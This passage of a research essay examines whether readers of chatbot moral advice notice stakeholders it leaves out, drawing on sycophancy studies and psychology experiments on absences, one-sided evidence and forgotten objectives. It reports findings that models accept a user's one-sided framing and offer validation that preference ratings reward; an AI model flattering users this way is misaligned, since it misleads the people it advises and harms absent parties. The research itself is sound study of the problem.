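First, the user decides who appears in the account. The woman who asks about her neighbour's driving writes about the hedge and her fear for the children on the street, because those are on her mind. She knows her own fear at first hand but can only guess what the car means to him, so her account can be lopsided even if she is honest. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between partners, describes research in which couples left the same exchange with little overlap in what they had experienced, yet believed they understood each other.

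The chatbot then answers within her account. On general requests for advice, *ELEPHANT* found that models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% of cases. Human advisers did so in 60%, so this is partly a limitation of all advice from strangers. Hedging does little to correct this. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini models about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around one reading of events. For example, a chatbot might say that the neighbour may be struggling with his eyesight without mentioning that he could have swerved to avoid a cat.

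Taking the user out of the question, so that the model has nobody to please, seems to be only a partial fix. When Cheng and Yu's team rewrote the questions in the third person, the models offered less emotional validation but still accepted the framing at high rates. This makes sense because "a woman whose neighbour drives dangerously" gives the model the same facts as "my neighbour drives dangerously", and both leave out the disabled wife.

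The user who reviews the answer also wrote the account, so her idea of a complete answer is likely to have the same gaps, and people can feel confident even when they have heard only one side. Asking her to imagine the neighbour's point of view may not help much. *ASIDE* cites a series of 25 experiments in which people understood others more accurately after hearing their perspective from them directly, but not after trying to imagine it. Those experiments tested how well people understood someone they already had in mind, so a reminder that the wife exists could still be useful. But they suggest that someone has to ask the neighbour for his side, because neither the user nor the chatbot can reconstruct it by thinking harder. The chatbot left out the promise to speak to him first, which would have led her to ask.

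Finally, the person with most reason to complain never sees the answer. A user who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot finds out when they cook it. The neighbour will learn that the user reported him, but not that a chatbot advised it without considering his wife. A mutual friend who gave the same advice might have to face him afterwards, and Cheng and Yu's team argue that this accountability keeps human advisers from siding too easily with whoever is talking to them.

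The absent party's lack of feedback also affects training, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers. In three collections of such ratings, the preferred answers to requests for advice were more validating than the rejected ones (38% against 33%) and gave less direct guidance. Preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing about equally often. So the raters seem to have neither rewarded nor penalised models for accepting a one-sided account, and training models on those ratings would have done little to make them question one.

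### Stakeholders who cannot speak for themselves

Unlike an absent neighbour, an animal cannot give its side if asked, and a user may not think of it as a party to the decision. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether putting glue traps for mice in a shared hallway is fair to the people downstairs. The chatbot discusses consent, cost and the neighbours' toddler, but does not mention that a mouse can take a long time to die on a glue trap or that other traps kill faster.

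*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) compares several benchmarks that test how models handle animal welfare. AnimalHarmBench (Kaņepājs et al., 2025) uses an AI judge to score answers across categories of animal harm. The SpeciesismBench paper, from the same year, reports that models recognise statements that rank animals below humans but rarely condemn them. The questions in tests like SpeciesismBench already mention the animal, so a good score shows little about whether a model would have thought of it unprompted.

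ANIMA, published in 2026, comes closer because it includes neutral prompts that have implications for animals without asking about them. It also has two-choice items, which *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses to measure a model's stance. In those items, even the answer that counts as wrong explicitly acknowledges the concern for animals before deciding against them. A model could do well on them and still never mention the mice to someone who asked only about the neighbours. MANTA, by Luong and colleagues, is the most relevant design. It places the animals' welfare in the background of a realistic request, scores whether the model raises it unprompted, and then applies three rounds of pressure to see whether the model drops the concern. The bullfight paper adds that a model that raises such concerns in conversation may still not act on them when it has tools, such as the ability to make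 bookings.

There seems to be no comparable test for future people, or for distant third parties such as the workers who sew a cheap shirt. MoReBench's Himalayan dilemma does include future patients, but it is about research that might help them, so models didn't have to think of them unaided. A proper test would not mention the absent parties in the question. It would also compare the models' answers with those of human advisers, since a newspaper columnist might forget future people just as often.

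A test of whether moral advice considers animals and future people would be harder to score than one about quarrels. Most people agree that a neighbour's wife matters, but they disagree about how much a mouse matters, and philosophers disagree about what anyone owes to people who may never exist. Reviewers could use a written list of stakeholders to remember animals such as mice, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

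### The objection that this is moralising

Many users would be annoyed by an adviser that raised every remotely affected party. Someone who asks whether to skip a cousin's wedding doesn't want to hear about the emissions from the flight, the caterers' wages and the fish on the menu. Such an answer would also be worse advice, because it would give too little attention to the cousin's feelings. In some cases, raising the other side could be harmful, such as telling a woman who asks whether to leave a violent husband how lonely he will be.

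Attempts to correct sycophancy give this objection some support. When Cheng and Yu's team told models to be less validating and less accepting of the user's framing where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction either almost everywhere or hardly at all. Asking the models for two opposite perspectives worked better. With that change, GPT-4o went from accepting the framing of general requests 34 percentage points more often than human advisers to accepting it 9 points less often. But the researchers warn that users may not want two opposing takes on a sensitive matter, and that asking for clarification every time would make conversations worse.

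Part of the reply is that most remote parties fail the test for an omission. The caterers' wages would rarely change whether someone should go to a wedding. The husband's loneliness shouldn't change whether the woman leaves, though her children's safety might well change how she does it. The mice pass the test, because one sentence about a quicker trap could spare them a good deal of suffering with almost no trouble to the user. This reply rules out most of the absurd cases, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since a careful adviser who thinks climate change is urgent may consider the flight relevant too.

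It also matters how the adviser raises an absent party. An adviser can bring up the neighbour's wife without passing judgement on the user, as moralising usually does, for instance by asking, "Does anyone else rely on his car?" In a quarrel, the adviser can also refrain from judging the person who isn't there. Anthropic holds that Claude should not confidently declare from a one-sided account that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. A chatbot can follow that rule and still help a frightened woman find somewhere safe to stay, because doing so doesn't require judging her husband's character.

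It is unclear whether users would accept this gentler kind of mention. In Cheng and Lee's experiments, participants rated the critical replies lower, but those replies condemned the user as well as raising the other side. Neither experiment on written dilemmas included a neutral reply that only raised the other side.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given readers moral advice with a stakeholder removed and counted how many noticed. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence on whether reviewers catch these omissions. Without it, the rest of the case depends on indirect evidence. *Justification optional* removed all the reasons from a chatbot's advice, rather than one affected person from an otherwise reasoned answer. Cheng and Lee's team changed the verdict and the content together, and measured what participants thought of the replies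 rather than what they found missing.

The experiment would use two versions of each answer, both with the same recommendation but one without the sentences about the neighbour's wife. Readers would see one version and say whether it left out anyone who mattered. The false-alarm rate would be how often they said the complete version had left someone out. The researchers should also vary whether the user's message mentions the wife. Readers could catch the omission by comparing the answer with the message if it mentions her, but otherwise they would have to think of her themselves.

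Research would benefit from including people who review advice about their own quarrels. They might be worse than strangers at noticing what the advice leaves out, because they wrote the one-sided account and have an interest in believing it. But they may also know relevant facts that a stranger doesn't. For example, a woman in a dispute with her neighbour may have seen the neighbour lift a wheelchair into the car.

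## Why absent things are harder to notice than present ones

The closest evidence on whether readers would notice a missing stakeholder comes from psychologists who have studied absence with pigeons, cards and charts. Their typical experiment uses two kinds of display that differ in a single feature. Half of the subjects have to learn to choose the display with the feature, and the other half have to learn to choose the one without it. The first group usually learns much faster, even though both groups have the same information. This difference is called the feature-positive effect.

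### Pigeons and a black dot

Jenkins and Sainsbury reported the feature-positive effect in pigeons in 1969 and 1970. Looney and Griffin describe the set-up in *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature* (1978). A disc lit up on every trial, and on half of the trials it also had a black dot. One group of pigeons could get food only when the dot was there, and the other group only when it wasn't. The first group was clearly better at learning when to peck. *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning* (Sainsbury, 1969), a thesis that Jenkins supervised, reports that pigeons fed only when the distinguishing feature was absent did not learn the difference at all. Other researchers later found the effect in rats, monkeys and honeybees.

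Hearst and Jenkins explained the difference between the groups in 1974 by what each part of the display predicts. For the first group, food always follows the dot but follows the lit disc only half the time. A pigeon that pecks at the best predictor of food will therefore peck at the dot and lose interest in discs without one. For the second group, food never follows the dot but still follows the lit disc half the time. The disc is now the best predictor, and it lights up on every trial, so the pigeon keeps pecking whether or not food is coming. Sainsbury's thesis had already tested two predictions of a similar theory, that the first group would peck at the dot and that the second would avoid it. The results supported the theory.

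A pigeon that avoids the dot may hardly look at the only signal to stop pecking. Looney and Griffin instead used a tone, which a pigeon can hear wherever it looks. When the tone and the light came together, the effect reversed. The pigeons learned well if the tone meant no food, but hardly pecked at the light if the tone meant food. When the tone came just before the light, the usual effect returned, and the birds took an average of 4.8 daily sessions to learn if the tone meant food and 8.6 if it meant none. Looney and Griffin concluded that no existing theory could predict all the results from rats, cats, pigeons and humans. They also cited Hearst's warning that examples of the effect might be only superficially related. It would therefore be rash to use the pigeon results to explain why a careless reader misses an omission.

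### Adults and the missing triangle

Newman, Wolff and Hearst established in 1980 that adults show the effect too. Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* describes one of their tasks. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, such as a triangle, a square, a circle and a T, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned whether they were right. They needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule when the good cards had a triangle, and 62.9 when the good cards lacked one. Eerland's *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (2012) reports that Newman and colleagues found a rather strong effect in all six experiments, although they varied the materials, feedback and instructions.

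*Concepts*, a classroom exercise from Tufts University, has a version with numbers. In it, 239, 639, 865 and 795 are correct, and 147, 724, 947 and 421 are wrong. What do the correct ones have in common?

It is much harder to notice that the correct numbers in a set all lack a 4 than to notice that they all contain one, as 147, 724, 947 and 421 do. According to Tufts University, the vast majority of students find the rule about presence within ten trials, and hardly anyone finds the rule about absence within twenty.

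In the harder puzzle, the wrong numbers all contain a 4, so a student could solve it by studying the wrong numbers. People seem to study the correct numbers instead and look for something in them. A reviewer who goes through an answer sentence by sentence does much the same.

### Searching for a circle without a line

The difficulty also appears in tasks that involve no learning. In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) had eight students look for one odd circle among others. A reader can try this by drawing eleven plain circles and a twelfth with a short line through the bottom. The twelfth is obvious at once. If eleven circles have the line and one doesn't, the one without it is surprisingly hard to find.

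Each extra circle in the display added about 4 milliseconds to the search when the target had the line, and about 20 when the target was the plain circle. If the plain circle wasn't there, each extra circle added about 39 milliseconds. The students missed the plain circle in 13.9% of the twelve-circle displays that contained it. Error rates in all the other conditions were below 4%.

Treisman and Souther explain this by how early vision works. The visual system registers simple features such as lines across the whole view at once, so a single line anywhere reveals the target. If every circle but one has a line, registering lines doesn't help, and the viewer has to check the circles one by one. The search times fit this account. On average, a viewer finds the plain circle halfway through the display, but she has to check every circle before concluding that it isn't there, which should take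 about twice as long per circle displayed.

The mechanism probably doesn't carry over to people reading advice, since they aren't scanning for lines. But the students had an easier job than a reviewer, because they knew exactly what they were looking for and the plain circle was still on the page. Treisman and Souther also distinguish features that must be replaced by another from features that can simply be removed. A patch that stops being red has to become some other colour, whereas a circle that loses its line is just a circle. Prose is like the circle, because deleting the sentence about the neighbour's disabled wife leaves no visible gap.

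Proofreading is a little closer to reviewing advice. Eerland describes a 1981 study by Healy in which people read passages and circled the spelling errors. They missed more errors when a letter had lost a part (a "c" in place of an "e") than when it had gained one (an "o" in place of a "c").

### Judging by what did not happen

Once people know about an absence, they also have to decide how much it matters. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues tested how people do this in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (2013), using problems about two decks of 100 cards. The table shows how many cards in each deck have a given letter on them. Whether a card has one letter is unrelated to whether it has another.

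| | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck 1 | 90 | 70 | 95 | 96 |
| Deck 2 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

Someone picks a deck at random and draws one card from it. The card has a B and a C, but no D or F. Which deck did it probably come from?

Most people say deck 1, because B and C are both much more common there. The chance of getting both letters is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 in deck 1 and 0.02 × 0.22 = 0.0044 in deck 2, which favours deck 1 by about 143 to 1. But nearly every card in deck 1 also has a D and an F. The chance that both are missing is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 in deck 1 and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 in deck 2, which favours deck 2 by 405 to 1. Dividing 405 by 143 gives odds of about 2.8 to 1 for deck 2, or a probability of 74%.

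The 126 students solved 18 problems. In each, the present letters were evidence for one deck and the absent letters for the other. On problems like this one, with two letters present and two absent, students chose the deck that the present letters favoured 54% of the time. They chose the correct deck, which the absent letters favoured, only 26% of the time, and otherwise called the decks equally likely. When the present letters favoured the correct deck, students were right 69% of the time. They were also more confident in answers that followed the present letters than in answers that followed the absent ones.

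Cherubini and colleagues had told the students which letters were missing from each card, so the students knew about the absences but gave them too little weight. Moral advice can involve the same kind of evidence. The neighbour's crash into a hedge counts against him, but he has had no other accident in sixty years, which counts in his favour. A user who mentions both facts may still find that the chatbot's answer, and her own reading of it, depend mainly on the crash.

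It is less clear that experts make this mistake in their own field. Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier direct test, a 1981 study of physicians in a real clinic by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead. The physicians did not significantly underestimate the diagnostic value of absent symptoms. The researchers were cautious about this result because real symptoms are correlated. If a patient who lacks one symptom always has another, a doctor can reach the right conclusion by attending only to the one that is present.

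There is also some evidence from written legal cases. Eerland and Rassin gave participants a case file about a fistfight, with a police report and witness statements. Some participants also read about a further investigation, such as a search of the victim's clothes for the suspect's fingerprints. Investigations that found something changed judgements of guilt more than those that found nothing. This may be reasonable, because a fingerprint is hard to explain away, whereas a man can easily be in a fight without leaving one. The card problems are better evidence of a mistake, because the right answer follows from the numbers.

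### Explanations, none of them settled

Newman and colleagues suggested that the effect is a sensible habit applied too widely. At any moment far more things are absent than present, so something that occurs is usually more informative than something that doesn't. If so, people should attend more to absences when absences are rare. Cherubini and colleagues tested this by varying how many letters were missing from the card. In three experiments, students relied less on the present letters when fewer letters were absent than present, but only when the decks were equally likely and the clues were weak.

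Rassin lists several other explanations. People may be more familiar with causes that are events, and a thing they can see is an obvious candidate for a rule. Memory may also matter, because a person only has to recognise a triangle that is on the card, but to use a missing one she has to recall that earlier cards had a triangle and, in principle, pick it out from endless other missing things.

According to Rassin, nobody has tested these explanations. He quotes Lotz and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that no single theory of learning can fully explain the effect unless we assume that people pay more attention to what is relevant.

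Knowing why reviewers miss omissions would make it easier to help them. If a reviewer overlooks the neighbour's wife because she is not thinking about omissions at all, a reminder to look for them might be enough. If she is looking for them but cannot think of who else might be affected, the reminder will not help, and she would do better with a list of the kinds of people to consider.

### What makes the effect smaller

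Reminders help in the laboratory. Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, told participants that the solution to a problem might lie in something being absent, and this reduced the feature positive effect. Cherubini and colleagues found that changing how numbers were presented did not reduce it. They gave one group the number of cards with each letter, another the number without it, and a third both. All three groups relied on the letters that were present to a similar extent.

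Whether people notice an absence also depends on which thing they use as the standard for comparison. In a 1986 study by Agostinelli and colleagues, which Eerland describes, participants saw line drawings and later judged whether a second drawing was the same. Those who hadn't expected a test noticed additions more often than deletions, while the reverse was true of those who knew a comparison was coming. The researchers proposed that people who expected a comparison took the first drawing as the standard and checked the new one against it, while the others started from the new drawing and compared it with their memory of the old one.

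This is the most encouraging result for reviewers of advice, because it suggests that people can notice absences well if they start from a complete version. A user might list the people affected before reading the chatbot's answer, then check the answer for each of them. Nobody seems to have tested this with advice. The participants also started from a complete drawing, whereas the user's list would have gaps.

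The effect also varies between people. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles, each with ten patterns of symbols on a single page. Some of the patterns included a cat, and the students had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted it. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five puzzles in which the clue was a symbol's presence and 2.52 of the five in which it was a symbol's absence. About 40% of the students did better with presences, 40% did equally well on both kinds, and 20% did better with absences. The average gap was much smaller than the one Newman and colleagues found, perhaps because the students could compare all ten patterns at once instead of remembering earlier cards.

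Choosing reviewers from the 20% who did better with absences may not help much. When Rassin retested another group of students after five weeks, their two scores correlated at only 0.34, so many who had done well with absences the first time would not have done so again.

### Asking people what is missing

The most recent experiment on reminders is also the one closest to reviewing. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed bar charts to 100 adults, most of them in the United States and Britain. One chart showed the energy sources of a country or region called E1, another showed its income distribution, and a third showed the kinds of political regime its people lived under. In each chart, E1 had most of its total in one category and little or nothing in others. For instance, it might get 70% of its energy from gas and none from hydropower.

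Half of the participants saw E1 next to a single world average, and the other half saw it next to two or three real examples, such as Costa Rica, Cuba and France for energy. Everyone first answered an open question about how E1 compared with the average or the examples. Then they went through the same charts again and named what they would expect to see in E1 that appeared to be "missing or notably minimal". The table gives the share of answers that mentioned an absence.

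| Chart | Open question, world average | Open question, examples | Asked what was missing, world average | Asked what was missing, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 28% | 58% | 88% | 94% |
| Income | 28% | 42% | 84% | 90% |
| Regimes | 36% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| All three | 30.7% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 91.3% |

Asking about absences raised the rate by 57 percentage points for people who saw the world average and by 41 points for those who saw examples. Ben Shoshan and colleagues conclude that people can perceive absences but attend to them only when prompted.

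The rise probably overstates how much the prompt helped people notice. A participant who answered the open question with "E1 is very democratic" counted as having detected nothing, but she may have seen that E1 had no autocracies and thought it not worth mentioning. The prompted question always came second, so everyone had already studied the charts once. Answers to it also counted as successes if they named a small amount instead of an absence, such as E1 having "far less hydropower" than the others.

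Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, scored the answers. Its scores were 92% accurate against those of a linguist who coded a fifth of the answers, so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the result. But the model was told to decide whether an answer conveyed the idea of absence, not to check that the category was really missing from the chart. People who have just been asked what is missing will naturally talk about absence.

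The advantage of examples over the world average is less certain. Ben Shoshan and colleagues suggest that people form stronger expectations when they have to work out what is normal from a few cases than when they are given an average. A simpler possibility is that seeing hydropower in several countries in a row made its absence from E1 more noticeable. The difference was statistically clear only for the energy chart. The test for the three charts together counted each person's three answers as if they came from three people, which overstates the certainty of the result. Which comparison participants saw made little difference once they had been asked what was missing.

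### From bar charts to moral advice

Ben Shoshan and colleagues believe that their findings extend to AI assistants, whose summaries often omit something that users would expect. This is plausible, but the charts made the task much easier than reviewing advice because each one showed the comparison that revealed the gap. A participant who had never thought about hydropower could see the bars for other countries and the empty space where E1's should have been. The woman who asks whether to report her neighbour reads a single answer, and nothing beside it mentions a wife. She is more like people shown a fault tree, a branching list of what might have gone wrong with a machine, with some of its branches removed.

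She could ask several chatbots the same question and compare their answers, much like seeing E1 next to Costa Rica, Cuba and France. If one answer mentioned the wife, the others would look incomplete. But all the chatbots would be relying on her account, so if it leaves out the wife, all their answers may too.

Every chart in the experiment also had something missing or nearly missing, so the experiment has a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 answers, 20 of which have an omission. Unprompted, she flags 8 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 complete answers, so two-thirds of her flags are right. When asked each time what is missing, she flags 18 of the 20 but also 32 of the 80, so only about a third of her flags are right. Asking might still be worthwhile if a false alarm takes her a minute's thought and an omission means a disabled woman loses her only transport,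 but nobody can judge that without knowing the false-alarm rate.

Asking what is missing makes false alarms more likely because it implies that something is. The charts limited these errors by offering only five or nine categories to choose from. Moral advice has no such limit, so a user who feels obliged to name something may pick someone with little stake in the decision, such as the garage that services the neighbour's car. Asking whether anything is missing might produce fewer false alarms, but users would perhaps also find fewer real omissions.

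How much a prompt helps probably depends on what the reviewer already knows. Asking the user what the answer has left out could well remind her of her promise to speak to the neighbour first, but it won't make her think of a voluntary driving assessment if she has never heard of one.

The laboratory results don't establish that reviewers will always find omissions harder to catch than errors. Doctors in one study missed the two equally often, and a false statement can be just as hard to spot as an omission if the reader doesn't know the facts.

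## Incomplete lists and half-told arguments that look complete

Psychologists have put people in much the same position as the reader of a single chatbot answer by showing them an incomplete list or only one side of a dispute. Because the experimenters knew what they had left out, they could measure how much people allowed for it.

### A fault tree with branches missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a complex system could break down. This one showed the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students estimated what percentage of failures belonged to each branch of the full tree. Two other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches.

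| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | – |
| Vandalism | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| *Correct figure for "all other problems"* | 8 | 47 | 61 |

The bottom row adds the missing branches' share to the original 8%. In the first pruned tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, and the students moved only 6 of them to "all other problems". In the second, they moved 15 of 53.

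Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. Their figure for "all other problems" was about half what it should have been, compared with about a third for the students. Mechanics know that ignitions fail, so simple ignorance can't explain their mistake.

Fischhoff and colleagues explained the result by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People don't think of a branch that is out of sight. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people also redefine the branches that remain. A student who thinks of a dead starter motor and finds no branch for it may count it as a battery problem. The rise in the battery's share from 26% to 43% fits this, but the shares had to add up to 100%, so some of the remaining branches would have risen anyway.

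In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested a third explanation alongside availability and ambiguity. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would make a low estimate for "all other problems" reasonable. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was. To isolate the effect of availability, they separately observed people thinking up causes.

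Trust could matter a good deal with AI advice, because a user who thinks chatbots are thorough may infer that anyone the answer doesn't mention is unimportant. But trust can't fully explain why people neglect missing material. The next experiments show that they also neglect it when an experimenter has told them it is missing.

Chatbots sometimes include a catch-all, such as advice to consider "anyone else who might be affected". In a sense this covers the neighbour's disabled wife, but it may count for less with the user than a sentence about her would. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky report in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that people generally judge a possibility to be more likely when its components are spelled out. People may weigh moral considerations in a similar way, but this is a guess, since the experiments measured estimates of probability and not how much people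 cared about anyone.

### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short accounts of legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager told a visiting union representative, David Thornton, to stop talking to staff on the shop floor and meet them in a back room. Thornton refused, the police arrested him, and he later sued the company for false arrest. His side argued that the store had allowed such conversations for three years and wanted to intimidate him. The company argued that the union contract gave the manager the right to insist.

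The first experiment involved 137 students and six cases. Some students acted as jurors, who read a neutral summary and both sides' arguments and then voted. The others read the summary with one side's arguments or with none, and guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. Their instructions included repeated reminders that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the summary, so the students could have worked out roughly what the missing side would say.

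People who read only one side's arguments did not allow enough for the arguments they had not seen. Those who read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors themselves predicted 11.3. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to nearly 5.

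Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Students who had heard only one side had more to be uncertain about, so their ranges should have been wider than the jurors'. Instead they were slightly narrower, at 10.4 votes compared with 11.1. Hearing only one side also reduced accuracy only a little. In the first experiment, students who had read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as the jurors, though those who had read only the plaintiff's were less accurate. The evidence that people lean towards the side they have heard is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hearing one side makes them overconfident.

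The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, though six cases are too few to be sure of this pattern. If the pattern holds, one-sided evidence is a particular problem in moral advice, because people tend to ask for advice when both sides have strong arguments.

Asking students about the arguments they hadn't read removed more than half of the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students each read one side of two cases. Half of them first said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between students who read the plaintiff's side and those who read the defendant's was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. Students who answered the question rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker. Brenner and colleagues infer that the bias comes mainly from failing to consider the other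 side, and less from thinking its case is poor.

The woman thinking of reporting her neighbour could ask herself the same question about his case for keeping his licence. That might well make her less certain, but she still wouldn't know about his wife. The students could reconstruct the missing arguments from a neutral summary, whereas she has only her own account and an answer based on it.

### Half an article

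In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher tested people who, unlike the students in the lawsuit experiments, had no warning that something was missing. They recruited 1,261 adults in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The choice was to merge the school with another or keep it separate and hope for rain.

The full article, which 252 people read, gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. Another 503 people read a version without the arguments for staying separate, and 506 read a version without the arguments for merging. Everyone then recommended what the school board should do.

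About 55% of people who read the full article recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against. Yet people who read only half the article rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as people who read all of it. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendations, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

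The adequacy ratings are an imprecise measure of whether participants thought they had enough information, because they also covered whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. Half an article can be as trustworthy as a whole one. But the results were similar when participants were asked more directly whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision. Every group averaged about two-thirds of the way up the scale.

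Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find the result obvious, since the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had withheld half the arguments. That is a fair criticism of the word "illusion", but the result is just as relevant to moral advice. A user often has no way of knowing what an answer leaves out, and in that case her feeling that it covers enough is no evidence that it does.

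Some participants who had read half the article then read the other half. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to keep their first view. About two-thirds did keep their original recommendation, but enough switched that 52% ended up favouring the merger, close to the 55% among people who had read everything from the start. Their average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67.

So the missing arguments still persuaded people who received them late. This is good news for users who get a second opinion, but the researchers point out that few people have strong feelings about a fictional school. They contrast their result with a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues on capital punishment, where people already held firm opinions and were harder to persuade. Someone who has been angry with her neighbour for months may also be harder to persuade.

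### The aims people forget

A reviewer could fill a gap in an answer if she had a fuller list of considerations in mind. But Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people's lists are short even when they are listing their own objectives.

In their first study, 62 business students imagined choosing a business school again and wrote down every aim that mattered to them. They then ticked the relevant aims on a master list of 28 and marked the ones they had already thought of. On average, they ticked 13.6 aims but had thought of only 6.0 of them, and 71% had missed at least one of their five most important aims. In a second study, 70 executive students ranked the aims a week after making their own lists, so they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had missed the aim they ranked first.

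Recognising something on a list is easier than recalling it, and people may tick items just to look thorough. A third study partly addresses these concerns. It followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about their aims. They rated the aims they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, not far below the 7.4 they gave to those they had named. They gave only 2.9 to the chance to mentor other employees, an aim the researchers had added as a check.

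The paper also describes Keeney's interviews with 12 executives of Seagate Software, which a disc-drive manufacturer was putting together from about a dozen acquisitions. On average, each executive named 14 of the 39 specific aims on the combined list. The executives later agreed that the whole list represented what the company wanted to achieve.

Nine of the 12 executives named an aim about what the company should do for its employees, seven named one for shareholders and six named one for customers. Only one named an aim for society, the group most removed from the executives, even though Keeney's questions covered it. Some executives may not have thought that a software company owed society anything in particular. Still, this is the closest these studies come to evidence of missing stakeholders.

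The other results concern people's own aims, which they have good reason to remember. Bond and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence that forgetting aims leads to worse decisions. But a reviewer who forgets half of her own aims is unlikely to think of everything that matters to other people.

### Getting more onto the list

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) examined why people miss so much. They asked students who had listed their aims in choosing a poster to explain the gaps. About half of those who gave a usable answer said that they had focused too narrowly, and just over a third said that they had not thought hard enough. The earlier data support the first explanation. When the researchers sorted the aims into four categories, people had named more aims than expected in their best category and far fewer in their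 worst. Similarly, a reviewer who starts by thinking about road safety may think of cyclists, schoolchildren and the neighbour himself, but not his wife.

In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 aims for an internship, and then each received one of six prompts to add to their list. The first was just a request to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a statement that people usually list less than half of their significant aims at the first attempt, and that most can add more.

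| Prompt | Aims added, on average | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Simple review | 0.55 | 20% |
| Told that people miss half, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Told the same, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Told the same, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Told the same, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Told the same, add more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking people whether they had missed anything barely helped, but it helped a lot to tell them that they almost certainly had. Participants rated the aims they then added as highly as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9). The four headings did not reliably improve on the warning alone. A user checking a chatbot's answer may therefore get more from the prompt "People usually miss half of what matters here. Who else is affected?" than from "Is anything missing?"

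In another experiment, some business students started with four sample aims at the top of the page. After allowing for the samples, they listed no more aims than students who started with a blank page. When shown the master list, they recognised more aims that they had missed, 10.8 compared with 7.9, though part of this difference may come from how the researchers counted the samples. Bond and colleagues connect the result to memory research in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

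This is another reason for users to write down who and what matters before they read an AI answer. The answer is in effect a set of examples, and good examples may hold a reader's attention as firmly as poor ones. The experiment used four short phrases rather than a fluent page of advice, so a real answer could have a weaker or stronger effect.

### Options that nobody mentions

People also overlook options, even ones they would recognize at once if reminded. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues begin *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009) with a customer who had spent nearly an hour unable to choose between a $1,000 Pioneer stereo and a $700 Sony. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs. The customer bought the Sony almost immediately. He could have worked out the $300 difference himself, but he had not thought about what else the money could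 buy.

An opportunity cost is the value of what someone gives up by making a choice. To test whether people consider it, Frederick and colleagues asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was "Not buy", 75% said they would. When it was "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases", which means the same thing, 55% did. In another experiment, 88 students chose between two real mugs and paid with money they had just earned. The share who chose the cheaper mug rose from 40% to 60% when its description mentioned the cash they would have left over.

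Thinking harder did not solve the problem. In a further experiment with 235 students, some had to list the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing. A reminder about leftover money affected their choices as much as it affected those of students who simply chose. Among the students who made lists, only 13% of those who didn't get the reminder mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30% of those who did.

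The reminder might have worked as a hint to be thrifty, so another experiment had students first list, in what looked like a separate study, things they would like to buy for about $20. Students who had made the list chose the cheaper of two phones 47% of the time, compared with 30% for those who had not.

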